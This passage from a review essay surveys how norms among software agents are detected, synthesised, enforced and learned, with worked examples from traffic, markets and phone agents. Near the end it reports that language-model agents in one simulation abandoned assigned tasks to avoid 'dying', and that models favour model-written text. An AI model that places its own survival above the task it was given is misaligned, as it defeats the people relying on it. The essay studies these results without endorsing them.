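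Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that a useful law is one under which agents can always reach their goals. That standard does not work well here. Haynes and colleagues consider it too strict, because it rules out a norm that helps almost every time, and too lenient, because it provides no way to rank two norms that both pass. A designer can learn more by simulating the system with and without the norm and comparing the results, though their reliability depends on how accurate the simulation is.

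Evaluating a norm requires more observation than detecting it, because someone has to see the norm's effects across the whole system. A designer could still publish its evaluation and let each agent decide whether to adopt the norm, although Haynes and colleagues found no research on this approach.

### Encouraging or discouraging it

Britain's campaign for seat belts shows how much the method can matter. From 1967, new cars had to have belts, and in the 1970s the government used popular public figures to promote them, but no more than 40 per cent of drivers wore them. In 1983 the government introduced a fine for not wearing one, along with intensive advertising. About 40 per cent of drivers wore belts a month before the law took effect, 50 per cent the day before and 95 per cent the day after, and the rate has stayed near 95 per cent. The timing suggests that the fine was decisive, though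 its effect is hard to measure separately from that of the advertising.

Giving agents information or an example to follow leaves them the most choice, and a designer can supply the example by adding influencer agents. Fines leave agents less choice, and it is hard to decide how large they should be. In a method by Villatoro and colleagues, the penalty rises slightly whenever the number of violators is growing and above a tolerated level, and falls otherwise. This method established a norm with less punishment than a fixed penalty did. The designer needs to know only how many agents violate the norm, but a persistent offender in an obedient group receives only a small penalty. Mahmoud and colleagues instead base the penalty on each agent's recent record, which requires the punisher to recognise repeat offenders.

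If agents punish violations themselves, the designer may have to restrain them. An agent can punish a rival too harshly in order to hurt it, and fear of this may keep others from joining a market where they could violate a norm by accident. Haynes and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to allow a punishment only if more than one agent supports it.

### Writing rules while the system runs

A designer can automate much of this cycle. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015) describes norm synthesis at run time, in which programs monitor a group of agents, write a rule when something goes wrong, and keep or drop it depending on what happens next. These rules are imposed, since the agents have no part in writing them, but they address behaviour that nobody had to predict. The agents may belong to different owners, and each remains free to break a rule.

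In a small junction made of nine cells, car A enters heading east and car B enters heading north. Neither stops, and they collide in the middle. The designer has defined two cars in the same cell as a conflict, so the program detects one.

The program then looks back one step and picks a car to blame. Suppose it picks A. Just before the crash, A had a car approaching from its right and nothing to its left or ahead, and it drove on. The program publishes a rule that forbids any car in that situation from driving on, which amounts to "give way to the right". If it had picked B, the rule would have been "give way to the left". The program's first choice is random, but later it looks up similar collisions and reuses the solution that has worked best.

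Next, the program measures whether the rule works:

effectiveness = times obeyed without a conflict / times obeyed

necessity = times broken with a conflict / times broken

Suppose the rule has applied to 50 cars. Of the 40 that stopped, 38 avoided a collision, so the rule's effectiveness is 95 per cent. Of the ten that drove on, six crashed, so the rule's necessity is 60 per cent. If the designer's threshold for both scores is 20 per cent, the rule stays.

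Later, traffic thins out, and ten more cars break the rule without crashing. The rule's necessity, measured on these recent cases, is zero, so the program drops it. If another collision of the same kind occurs, the program attributes it to the other car and tries the opposite rule.

A norm's necessity can be measured only if some agents disobey it. If all cars stopped, or their software prevented them from driving on, the program could not determine whether the rule was still needed. Regimentation therefore removes information that a designer needs to revise a norm.

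### How well did the rules work?

Morales tested the simplest program, called BASE, on a simulated junction where cars filled 41 to 48 per cent of the cells. In a typical run, cars ignored the rules 10 per cent of the time. The first collision came at step 12, and BASE wrote its last rule at step 309. By then it had adopted 16 of 216 possible rules. Over the next 5,000 steps, the existing rules covered every collision that occurred, and cars that obeyed the rules caused none.

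The designer specified what to prevent and left BASE to choose the rules. The results were fairly predictable. In 100 runs, BASE settled on only seven different sets of rules, and 81 of the runs ended with one of the two most common sets.

The rules also restricted drivers more than necessary. Six of the 16 were versions of "give way to the left" and five were versions of "give way to the right", although either kind alone would have been enough. BASE scores each rule separately, so it cannot detect when one makes another redundant. A later program, LION, checks for rules that can replace each other and keeps only one kind.

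BASE also combines effectiveness and necessity into a single score, the share of all cases in which obedience went well or disobedience went badly. If 40 cars obey a rule and ten disobey it, all without a collision, the rule scores 80 per cent and BASE keeps it, even though it is unnecessary. Morales recognised this weakness, and the later programs score effectiveness and necessity separately.

A more serious limitation is that BASE needs agents that mostly obey the rules. When cars broke the rules 10 per cent of the time, it settled on a stable set of rules in every run. It did so less often at 20 per cent and never above 30 per cent, where the scores moved back and forth across the threshold, so BASE kept dropping rules and bringing them back.

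The method also assumes that one agent's visible action in the previous step caused the conflict. This is reasonable for a crash but fits high prices poorly, because the harm comes from several sellers' conduct over weeks.

### Changing the interaction instead

Sometimes a designer can remove the reason for a pattern of behavior without regulating anyone's conduct. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces trading firms' race for speed between Chicago and New York to the rule that exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time. When a price changes in Chicago, the first order to reach New York can trade at the old price there, and an order that arrives just behind it gets nothing, so even a tiny lead can decide which firm profits.

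They proposed settling orders in frequent batches instead, each at a single price. Suppose a batch covers 100 milliseconds. A firm with a round trip of 8.5 milliseconds receives news from Chicago 2.25 milliseconds before a firm with a round trip of 13 milliseconds. Under continuous trading, that lead can decide every race. With batches, it matters only if the deadline falls between the two arrivals, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Otherwise, both orders enter the same batch, and the firms have to compete on price.

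The exchange doesn't need to monitor the firms or decide who is at fault. Firms can still buy faster equipment, but they have much less reason to. The exchange does need control over the trading rules, however, and firms might take their orders to a rival exchange that still trades continuously. Someone also has to decide first that the race is wasteful.

Designers can also change who interacts with whom. To dissolve local conventions, Villatoro and colleagues had agents find where two conventions met, recognise the patterns of links that protected the local one, and rewire those links. Garlick and Chli simulated a curfew that stopped agents from meeting, and found that it slowed the spread of unrest. Neither method depends on whether the norm it targets is harmful, so a designer could use a curfew just as easily against a justified protest.

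### Selecting agents and patching them

A designer can also influence norms by deciding which agents remain in the group. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Shimin Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called EvolutionaryAgent, in which the designer provides initial norms and a direction for their development. An evaluator scores how well each language-model agent's conduct fits the current norms. High scorers survive and produce new agents, while low scorers disappear. In simulations, the agents came to fit the changing norms better and remained capable at ordinary tasks. No agent has to follow a particular rule, but the evaluator's standards largely determine what the group becomes.

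*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) keeps the same agents and corrects them as they run. The framework records their actions and monitors figures such as inequality for a lasting change. At each step, it takes the amount by which a figure exceeds its normal level, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total. If inequality is normally 0.20, the allowance is 0.02 and inequality stays at 0.27, the total grows by 0.05 per step. With an alarm threshold of 1, the alarm goes off after about 20 steps. The framework adjusts the threshold automatically to keep false alarms rare.

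After an alarm, the framework estimates which agents' earlier actions contributed most to the problem. It first reduces those agents' rewards. If that fails, it patches their software so that they cannot take the prohibited action, which is regimentation applied only to selected offenders. In the full design, it can also weaken the links between agents suspected of collusion.

Alqithami compared the framework with ordinary learning agents in 87,480 simulated runs, which covered 324 combinations of conditions. The framework reduced violations in 96 per cent of the combinations, with a median reduction of 11.9 per cent, and hardly changed the agents' total reward. When Alqithami planted hostile agents, the framework took a median of 71 steps to detect a violation. When these agents made up 10 per cent of the group, the framework's top suspect was correct 97 per cent of the time. Planted offenders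 are easier to detect than a norm that everyone follows, because such a norm has no obvious culprit.

In one test, agents requested shares of a limited resource, and taking too large a share counted as a violation. The table shows the proportion of interactions that broke this rule when no hostile agents were present.

| Agents | No framework | Full framework | Penalties only | Patches only | Fixed limit |
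|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.0% | 41.1% | 52.0% | 41.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 75.4% | 62.6% | 75.4% | 62.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 63.4% | 70.8% | 63.0% | 0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from patches, and penalties alone had no effect. This matters because an operator that hosts other firms' agents can usually fine them but can't rewrite their software. Even with patches, most interactions in the larger groups still broke the rule.

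The fixed limit eliminated violations by blocking excessive requests. With 100 agents, it also produced about 11 per cent more total reward than the framework and distributed it more equally. A designer who can state a limit and enforce it on everyone should therefore do so. Adaptive correction is more useful where the designer cannot block the action directly, but the patches that made it work in this test require much the same power.

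Alqithami also proved an upper limit on the long-run share of violations:

limit = α*H* / (λ*H* − *g*)

Here α is the permitted rate of false alarms, *H* is the number of steps a penalty lasts, λ is the penalty per step, and *g* is the most an offender can expect to gain. With α at 5 per cent and *H* at 25, the numerator is 1.25, so the limit falls below 100 per cent, and rules anything out, only if the total penalty exceeds *g* by more than 1.25. The proof also concerns penalties, the part of the framework that had no visible effect in this test.

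### From simulation to deployment

Morales's cars, the EvolutionaryAgent societies and Alqithami's resource-sharing agents exist only in simulations. Alqithami's design includes a tamper-proof record of events, but the experiments used an ordinary log instead, so they do not show how the framework would perform if agents tried to falsify the record.

Simulated designers also have advantages that real ones lack. They can see every action, repeat a run with a different rule, and let a thousand cars crash to learn from the crashes. BASE writes a rule only after a conflict, so the operator of a real junction would have to train it in a simulator first and hope that real drivers behave like the simulated ones.

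On Moltbook, a running system, limits on posting worked at once and general advice did not. This is some evidence for changing what agents can do or routinely do, but it concerns rules that the operator wrote rather than norms that the agents had formed.

### What the measure leaves out

All these methods need a measure of success, and the agents can defeat any goal that the designer leaves out of it. Suppose the designer of the junction program wants to prevent collisions and keep traffic flowing, but leaves traffic flow out of the measure. If the program adopts both "give way to the right" and "give way to the left", two cars can each stop for the other. They don't collide, so both rules have an effectiveness of 100 per cent, even though neither car moves.

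Similarly, in Alqithami's resource-sharing test, the framework reduced excessive requests in groups of 50 and 100 agents, but the resource was distributed less equally than without it. On a scale where 0 means perfect equality, inequality rose from 0.141 to 0.156 with 50 agents and from 0.159 to 0.167 with 100. These increases are small, but a designer who looked only at violations would have missed them.

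Letting users define the problem does not solve this either. Morales also simulated an online community of 100 users in which complaints about spam counted as conflicts. In one version, 30 users complained about spam and the other 70 posted it. A program called DESMON adopted a rule against spam when the threshold was 10 per cent, but none when it was 50 per cent. The spam annoyed the 30 users equally in both cases, so whether their objections counted depended on the threshold the designer chose.

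People also don't complain about harm they can't see. If sellers' agents have kept kettle prices high since the marketplace opened, buyers have no lower price to compare them with and may never complain. An operator that judges norms by complaints and commission would approve of this pricing norm.

### Can repeated revision fix the measure?

One reply is that the designer can correct an incomplete measure later. At the junction, the designer could notice the queues and tell the program to count a long wait as a conflict too. Obeying both rules would then lead to a conflict, so their effectiveness would fall and the program would drop at least one of them. The designer would not have to know in advance which rule to remove.

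Agents could help find what is missing. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, propose that agents should be able to request a new norm or a change to an existing one. An agent might do so because obeying a norm causes a conflict, or because breaking it is repeatedly the sensible choice. Agents may notice such problems long before an outside observer does. Specialised agents would then draft and debate a norm, and a final authority, possibly a person, would approve or reject it. This is a position paper without experiments, but it addresses a weakness of automatic evaluation, which can respond only to problems that the designer has defined.

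Revision has limits, however. Repeating an evaluation with the same measure will miss the same harms, so someone has to notice them by other means. Buyers' agents could report suspicious prices, but in the earthquake example, the injured people in the remote valley have no agent to make a request for them. Sellers' agents could also use the same channel to ask for norms that keep prices high.

Each factor added to the measure also has to be weighed against the others. Once both crashes and delays count, the designer has to decide how many minutes of waiting are as bad as one crash. Haynes and colleagues describe a system by Bou and colleagues that scores traffic rules by collisions, traffic flow and other factors, and any such score requires this kind of decision. The right weighting depends on what people value, so the designer can't find it through more observation.

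Frequent revision can itself cause harm. BASE's constant rule changes at high violation rates would leave drivers unsure which rules applied, and Morris-Martin and colleagues warn that repeated rule-making could destabilise a system. Waiting for more evidence makes the rules steadier but lets the harm continue. By the time the designer is sure, the norm may be so established that it would persist even if its original cause were removed.

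Human approval can catch some bad revisions, but it depends on the person and the system having the same understanding of the system's goals. Morris-Martin and colleagues point out that otherwise each may have to prove it is right, and the system might need a further procedure to settle the dispute.

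## How can agents keep their autonomy and still serve human objectives?

An agent that asks for a new norm has to know that norms exist and be able to judge whether they work, and many agents can do neither. How much an agent knows about norms affects what it can decide and where people can bring in their own objectives.

| Agent | What it can decide | Where a human objective enters |
|---|---|---|
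| Unaware of norms | How to act, given the rewards and penalties it receives | The rewards, the penalties and the available actions |
| Weighs whether to comply | Whether to follow a norm in a particular case | The norms it knows and the cost of breaking each one |
| Helps make and revise norms | Which norms to keep, change or propose | The values it judges norms by, and the procedure for approving changes |

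Suppose an agent decides whether its owner's phone rings. An agent that is unaware of norms may keep the phone silent in meetings only because it has lost points for letting it ring there. An agent that weighs norms knows the rule "ignore calls during a meeting" and can break it for an urgent call. An agent that helps make norms can also propose exempting urgent calls for everyone, because it judges the current rule by some standard, such as helping people reach each other, and finds that the rule does badly.

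### Practising on a pointless rule

Agents with no concept of a norm can still learn to uphold one. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents in groups of eight to collect berries in a simulated world. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate it earned only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which berry was poisonous.

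In some runs the researchers made the poisonous berry taboo. Eating it marked an agent with a change of colour that the other agents could see but the offender could not. Agents could zap each other with a beam that took 35 points from the target. An attacker lost 20 points for zapping an unmarked agent and gained 15 for zapping a marked one. Eating a taboo berry for 4 points therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent, even if the agent never learns about the poison.

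Agents learned to avoid the poison only with the taboo, and groups that had it earned more in the end, even after losses from punishment. Adding a "silly rule", a second taboo that banned a harmless berry, raised the group's earnings further for part of the training.

Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. Chasing and zapping an offender takes the same skill whichever rule it broke, but an agent has to learn separately what each rule forbids. The silly rule produced more offenders, which gave agents more practice at punishing. They became good at it sooner, so others learned sooner to avoid the poisonous berry.

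The gain in earnings was significant in only three of ten stages of training, all near the middle. An earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), suggests that later in training, the earnings agents lost by upholding a useless rule may have cancelled the benefit. It also acknowledges that the experiment did not show norms emerging. The researchers chose the taboo berries, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. They set the human objective by choosing the taboos, and the agents enforced both the useful taboo and the useless one.

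### Learning what the group disapproves of

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) did not specify what the norm would be. They gave each agent a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish what the agent sees another agent doing. The classifier learns from a public record of punishments and of occasions when an agent could have punished another but didn't. An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts that the group would, and loses twice as much for punishing when the classifier predicts that the group wouldn't. It earns nothing extra for obeying, so it obeys only to avoid punishment.

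In one test, agents planted and ate red, green and blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of the field it filled, so the group did best by planting only one. Half the agents got double rewards from red berries, and the other half got them from green. Across 20 runs, agents with classifiers concentrated more on a single colour and earned more in total than ordinary learning agents.

In some runs that colour was blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who didn't, their classifiers learned to classify blue as approved, and the habit reinforced itself. The researchers had given agents a motive to punish what the group punishes, which helps a group agree but doesn't ensure that it agrees on anything good. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their design might select only harmful norms.

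People can influence such agents by adding to the public record of sanctions. For example, a human driver can honk at a self-driving car, and a customer can leave a one-star review. Nobody has to see or change the agents' rewards, which may be private. But the classifier learns from all sanctions alike, so if agents issue most of them, human disapproval may have little effect.

Success also removes the evidence the classifier learns from. When agents stop doing something, nobody punishes it, and the classifier may stop predicting the group's disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore stopped training the classifiers after a fixed period. When the classifiers kept learning in a second game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. A frozen classifier avoids this problem, but it cannot learn a new norm that people later want.

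### Inferring rules from what others avoid

Obedience is also evidence of a norm, but an agent that learns only from sanctions makes little use of it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, designed agents that assume others pursue their own interests while following a shared set of rules. When others pass up something they would normally want, these agents treat that as evidence of a rule, as Oren and Meneguzzi's method does with roads that nobody takes.

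Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the rule "take no apples from another agent's territory" exists. Agents walk past such apples 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists, and 50 per cent of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each time the newcomer sees an agent walk past, it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After ten sightings, it is 97 per cent sure. If it then sees one theft, it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and its confidence drops to 76 per cent.

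In the main experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as cleaning the river when it was more than 30 per cent polluted. The newcomer had to find these norms among 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error can take millions.

The newcomer also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end it was confident of 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the rules it was confident of were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. Some of the false ones overlapped with real norms. Others came from coincidence, such as a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. Nobody broke this rule because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty.

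The newcomer also missed a real norm, which was that farmers should pay the cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase a cleaner to pay them and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence that no such duty existed, and its confidence in the norm averaged only 40 per cent.

Duties were also harder to pass on than bans. When newcomers gradually replaced older agents, a ban on overharvesting survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the group lost the duties even with lifespans of 600 steps. Few agents shared the same role, so newcomers had few examples to copy. Agents that kept reconsidering which norms to follow also often abandoned a task halfway. If this holds more widely, a group may lose a human objective that requires effort, such as keeping a river clean, sooner than one that only requires restraint.

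Three newcomers without any experienced agents also came to share a set of norms, though many of these served no purpose. In all the experiments, the researchers had built in the motive to comply by deducting points internally when an agent broke a rule it believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that motivation is less of a problem for machines than for people, since designers can often build it in. A marketplace can't build it into other firms' agents, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions matter in such cases.

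Later systems apply similar ideas to language models. Anagnou and Salge describe agents that store norms explicitly, and a design by Salmani and Lewis (2025) in which a second model checks an agent's responses against social expectations. Anagnou and Salge consider this work a promising route to alignment, though it covers only norms that designers put in.

### Explaining a broken norm

An agent that represents its norms explicitly can explain to others why it broke one. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) used agents that control phones to study the effects of such explanations.

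In one example, Alice is in a meeting when a family member makes an urgent call. Her agent follows three norms, each with a value based on the rewards it has brought. These values might be 0.5 for "ring for urgent calls", 0.3 for "ring for family" and 0.6 for "ignore calls during a meeting". The two norms for ringing would then total 0.8, which is more than 0.6, so the phone would ring. The actual method also weights each norm by how accurately it has predicted rewards.

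Bob is in the same meeting. Without an explanation, his agent sees only that Alice's agent broke the meeting norm and penalises the violation. If Alice's agent lists the norms it acted on, Bob's agent considers only the ones it also follows. Bob's agent has no norm about family, but if it values urgent calls at 0.7 and quiet meetings at 0.6, it accepts the explanation and imposes no penalty.

If Bob's agent valued urgent calls at only 0.4, it would reject the explanation. Suppose Alice's agent then receives an overall reward of −1. It moves the value of each norm it acted on a tenth of the way towards that reward, so urgent calls fall from 0.5 to 0.35 and family calls from 0.3 to 0.17. Their total is now 0.52, which is below the meeting norm's value, so the phone will stay silent next time.

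The norms can also change. Each agent runs a genetic algorithm that combines the agent's more successful rules and randomly adds or removes conditions. For example, "ignore calls during a meeting" might become "ignore calls during a meeting unless they are urgent". An agent can keep only a limited number of rules and tends to delete those that predict rewards poorly, so the revised norm survives if it predicts them well.

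Agrawal and colleagues ran simulations with and without explanations. Pragmatic agents gave everyone's payoff equal weight, selfish agents considered only their own, and considerate agents considered only others'.

| Agents | Payoff without explanations | Payoff with explanations | Actions others accepted, without | Actions others accepted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 1.21 | 1.94 | 56% | 89% |
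| Selfish | 1.10 | 1.55 | 49% | 68% |
| Considerate | 0.97 | 1.93 | 70% | 77% |

Explanations also changed which norms emerged among pragmatic agents. These agents rang for every call when there were explanations, but otherwise settled on cautious norms, such as ringing for urgent calls or for people they knew. Selfish agents developed the same norms with or without explanations, ringing for urgent calls and ignoring casual calls from strangers, although explanations did change how others reacted.

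These norms emerged among agents that started with no rules, but the researchers chose the payoffs, which account for part of the benefit. When a phone rings in a meeting or library, a neighbour normally loses 1 point, but gains 1 point if the neighbour's agent accepts an explanation. Agents also accept explanations more readily when they would have done the same, so once most of them ring for every call, almost any explanation succeeds. Someone trying to read in the library might still object to the noise, even if their agent has accepted the explanation.

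The simulation therefore gives better evidence that explanations can prevent unnecessary penalties than that they lead to better norms. Alqithami cites a related finding by Tzeng and colleagues that telling or hinting enforced norms faster than sanctions alone.

### Choosing norms by their effects on people

Agents that revise norms need a standard for deciding which revision is better, and the phone example can show how much depends on that standard. Suppose a friend calls someone in a library five times, and four of the calls are urgent. Under Agrawal and colleagues' payoffs without explanations, two possible norms compare as follows.

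| Norm | Person called | Caller | Neighbour | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring for every call | 4.5 | 4.5 | −5 | 4 | −5 |
| Ignore every call | −2 | −4.5 | 5 | −1.5 | −4.5 |

Ringing gives a much better total, but silence is slightly better by the position of the worst-off person, who is the caller at −4.5 under silence and the neighbour at −5 under ringing. Judging norms by the worst-off person's position is an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate and colleagues, 2024) applies it to agents that learn norms. According to Alqithami, this method steers emergent norms towards lower inequality. It need not do so in every case, since the gap between the best-off and worst-off person in the library is 9.5 points under either norm.

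The standard also favors even a small gain for the worst-off person, however much the others lose. Here the worst-off position improves by half a point, while the total falls by 5.5. Whether that is fair is a moral question that can't be answered from the payoffs.

Sometimes a better proposal avoids the dilemma. If the phone rings only for urgent calls, the person called gets 4, the caller 3.5 and the neighbour −3. The total rises to 4.5, and the worst-off person does better than under either of the other norms. This norm could not have been chosen under either standard if nobody had proposed it, which is one reason to let agents suggest refinements.

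Another approach starts from stated values instead of payoffs. As *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes it, Montes and Sierra propose a method for finding the norms that best promote a given set of values. Suppose the library cares about reachability, measured by the share of urgent calls that ring, and quiet, measured by the share of calls that disturb nobody. Ignoring every call scores 0 for reachability and 1 for quiet. Ringing only for urgent calls scores 1 and 0.2. If reachability has weight *w* and quiet has weight 1 − *w*, ringing for urgent calls is better when

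*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) > 1 − *w*

which means that *w* must be above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The agents can do this calculation and search for better norms once people have supplied the values, the measures and the weights. When people disagree about the weights, the designer needs a way to combine their views. Serramia and colleagues, whom Alqithami also cites, look for "consensus norms" that balance the interests of different stakeholders.

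### Norms that fit an agent's role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow norms appropriate to their social roles. They think it is a mistake to have agents learn and satisfy people's preferences instead, which is the approach in much of the research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values). Learning preferences might seem simpler than requiring people to state what they value.

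They argue, in part, that preferences are a poor guide to what one person values. People choose inconsistently, change their minds and want different things in different settings. They form preferences from reasons and values, some of which they may be unable to weigh on a single scale. An agent that sees only someone's choices has to guess how those choices relate to what the person cares about, and very different guesses can fit the same behaviour.

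More problems arise when an agent serves many people. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a vaccination campaign in which agents could act for both patients and medical staff. One patient asks for an early appointment because he cares for a vulnerable relative, but doses are scarce.

If John's agent simply maximised his preferences, it might exaggerate his duties as a carer. If the clinic's scheduling agent maximised the sum of everyone's stated preferences, it would reward whoever claimed the greatest need. Norms for each role would require John's agent to present his case honestly and the scheduling agent to apply the eligibility policy equally to everyone. Both agents would still have decisions to make. For example, the scheduling agent could rearrange appointments to avoid wasting thawed doses.

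Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that all stakeholders should negotiate and agree on these norms. The stakeholders don't have to share all their values. People who disagree about religion or politics may still agree on what a vaccine scheduler should do. Different systems can then follow different norms, instead of one powerful system trying to satisfy the combined preferences of humanity. The paper broadly surveys arguments and sets out a research agenda, and it doesn't claim to prove its case or test a working system.

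### Whose values count?

The proposal narrows the disagreement about values, but someone still has to decide who the relevant stakeholders are. In Kampik and colleagues' example, John lives in one state and belongs to a clinic in another, and each state has its own health policy. If the two policies treat carers differently, the scheduling agent can't work out what to do from the instruction "follow the norms of your role".

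Requiring everyone to agree also gives each party a veto. In the online marketplace, sellers could block any norm that lowered prices, so prices would stay high. A majority vote would avoid this but could ignore a small group with a strong objection. A set of role norms therefore needs a legitimate way to settle disputes, as well as a list of the people it affects.

Agents that learn policies from past cases also need a way to keep up with changes. Eligibility for a vaccine may change when a new variant appears, and without updates the agents would keep applying the old policy. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises a similar concern about agents that learn social norms from texts such as children's stories. Stories from 20 years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that people have since abandoned, and agents trained on them could help preserve those ideas.

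### Do stated norms match conduct?

An agent may accurately repeat a norm that people have agreed on, yet not follow it. Anagnou and Salge argue that researchers need a way to study which norms arise spontaneously among language models before norms can serve as a target for alignment.

Models also have tendencies that nobody stated as norms. In a study by Laurito and colleagues (2025), described by Anagnou and Salge, language models chose between human-written and model-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. They preferred the model-written versions more often than human raters did. An agent with this tendency could appear to follow a stated norm of fair purchasing and still favour firms that use language models to write their descriptions.

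Agrawal and colleagues' phone agents avoid part of this problem because the norms they give as reasons are the ones that determined their actions. The reasons a language model gives may not be the ones that determined its action, but an operator can test them. If an agent says that it rang in a meeting because the call was urgent, the operator can replay the situation with a casual call and see whether it stays silent. Anagnou and Salge similarly suggest replaying logs from running systems to apply their tests for norms to whole groups.

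Such tests are easier for precise norms. We can predict when an agent that follows "ring only for urgent calls" will ring, but almost anything an agent does may be compatible with "be a good assistant."

### Can people rely on an agent that may disobey?

An agent that can break a norm for a good reason can also break it for a bad one. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami (2025), which Anagnou and Salge also describe, agents learned only that they would die if their energy fell below zero. Nobody told them to value survival above their task, but some abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone, and compliance fell to 33 per cent in GPT-4o and several other models of that time.

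A designer can give an agent more reason to obey a rule by raising the agent's internal penalty for breaking it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's model, the expected penalty is this internal penalty multiplied by the agent's confidence that the rule exists. Suppose a farmer agent can save 5 points by not paying the cleaner, and is 40 per cent sure that payment is a duty. If the internal penalty is 10 points, the expected penalty is 4, so the farmer doesn't pay the cleaner. If the internal penalty is 20 points, the expected penalty is 8, so the farmer pays.

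The agent keeps some freedom under the higher penalty, since it would still break the rule to save more than 8 points. But the penalty applies to everything the agent believes to be a rule, including false ones. The newcomer that wrongly inferred a ban on moving when the river was heavily polluted would now be more likely to obey it and stand still when the river most needed cleaning.
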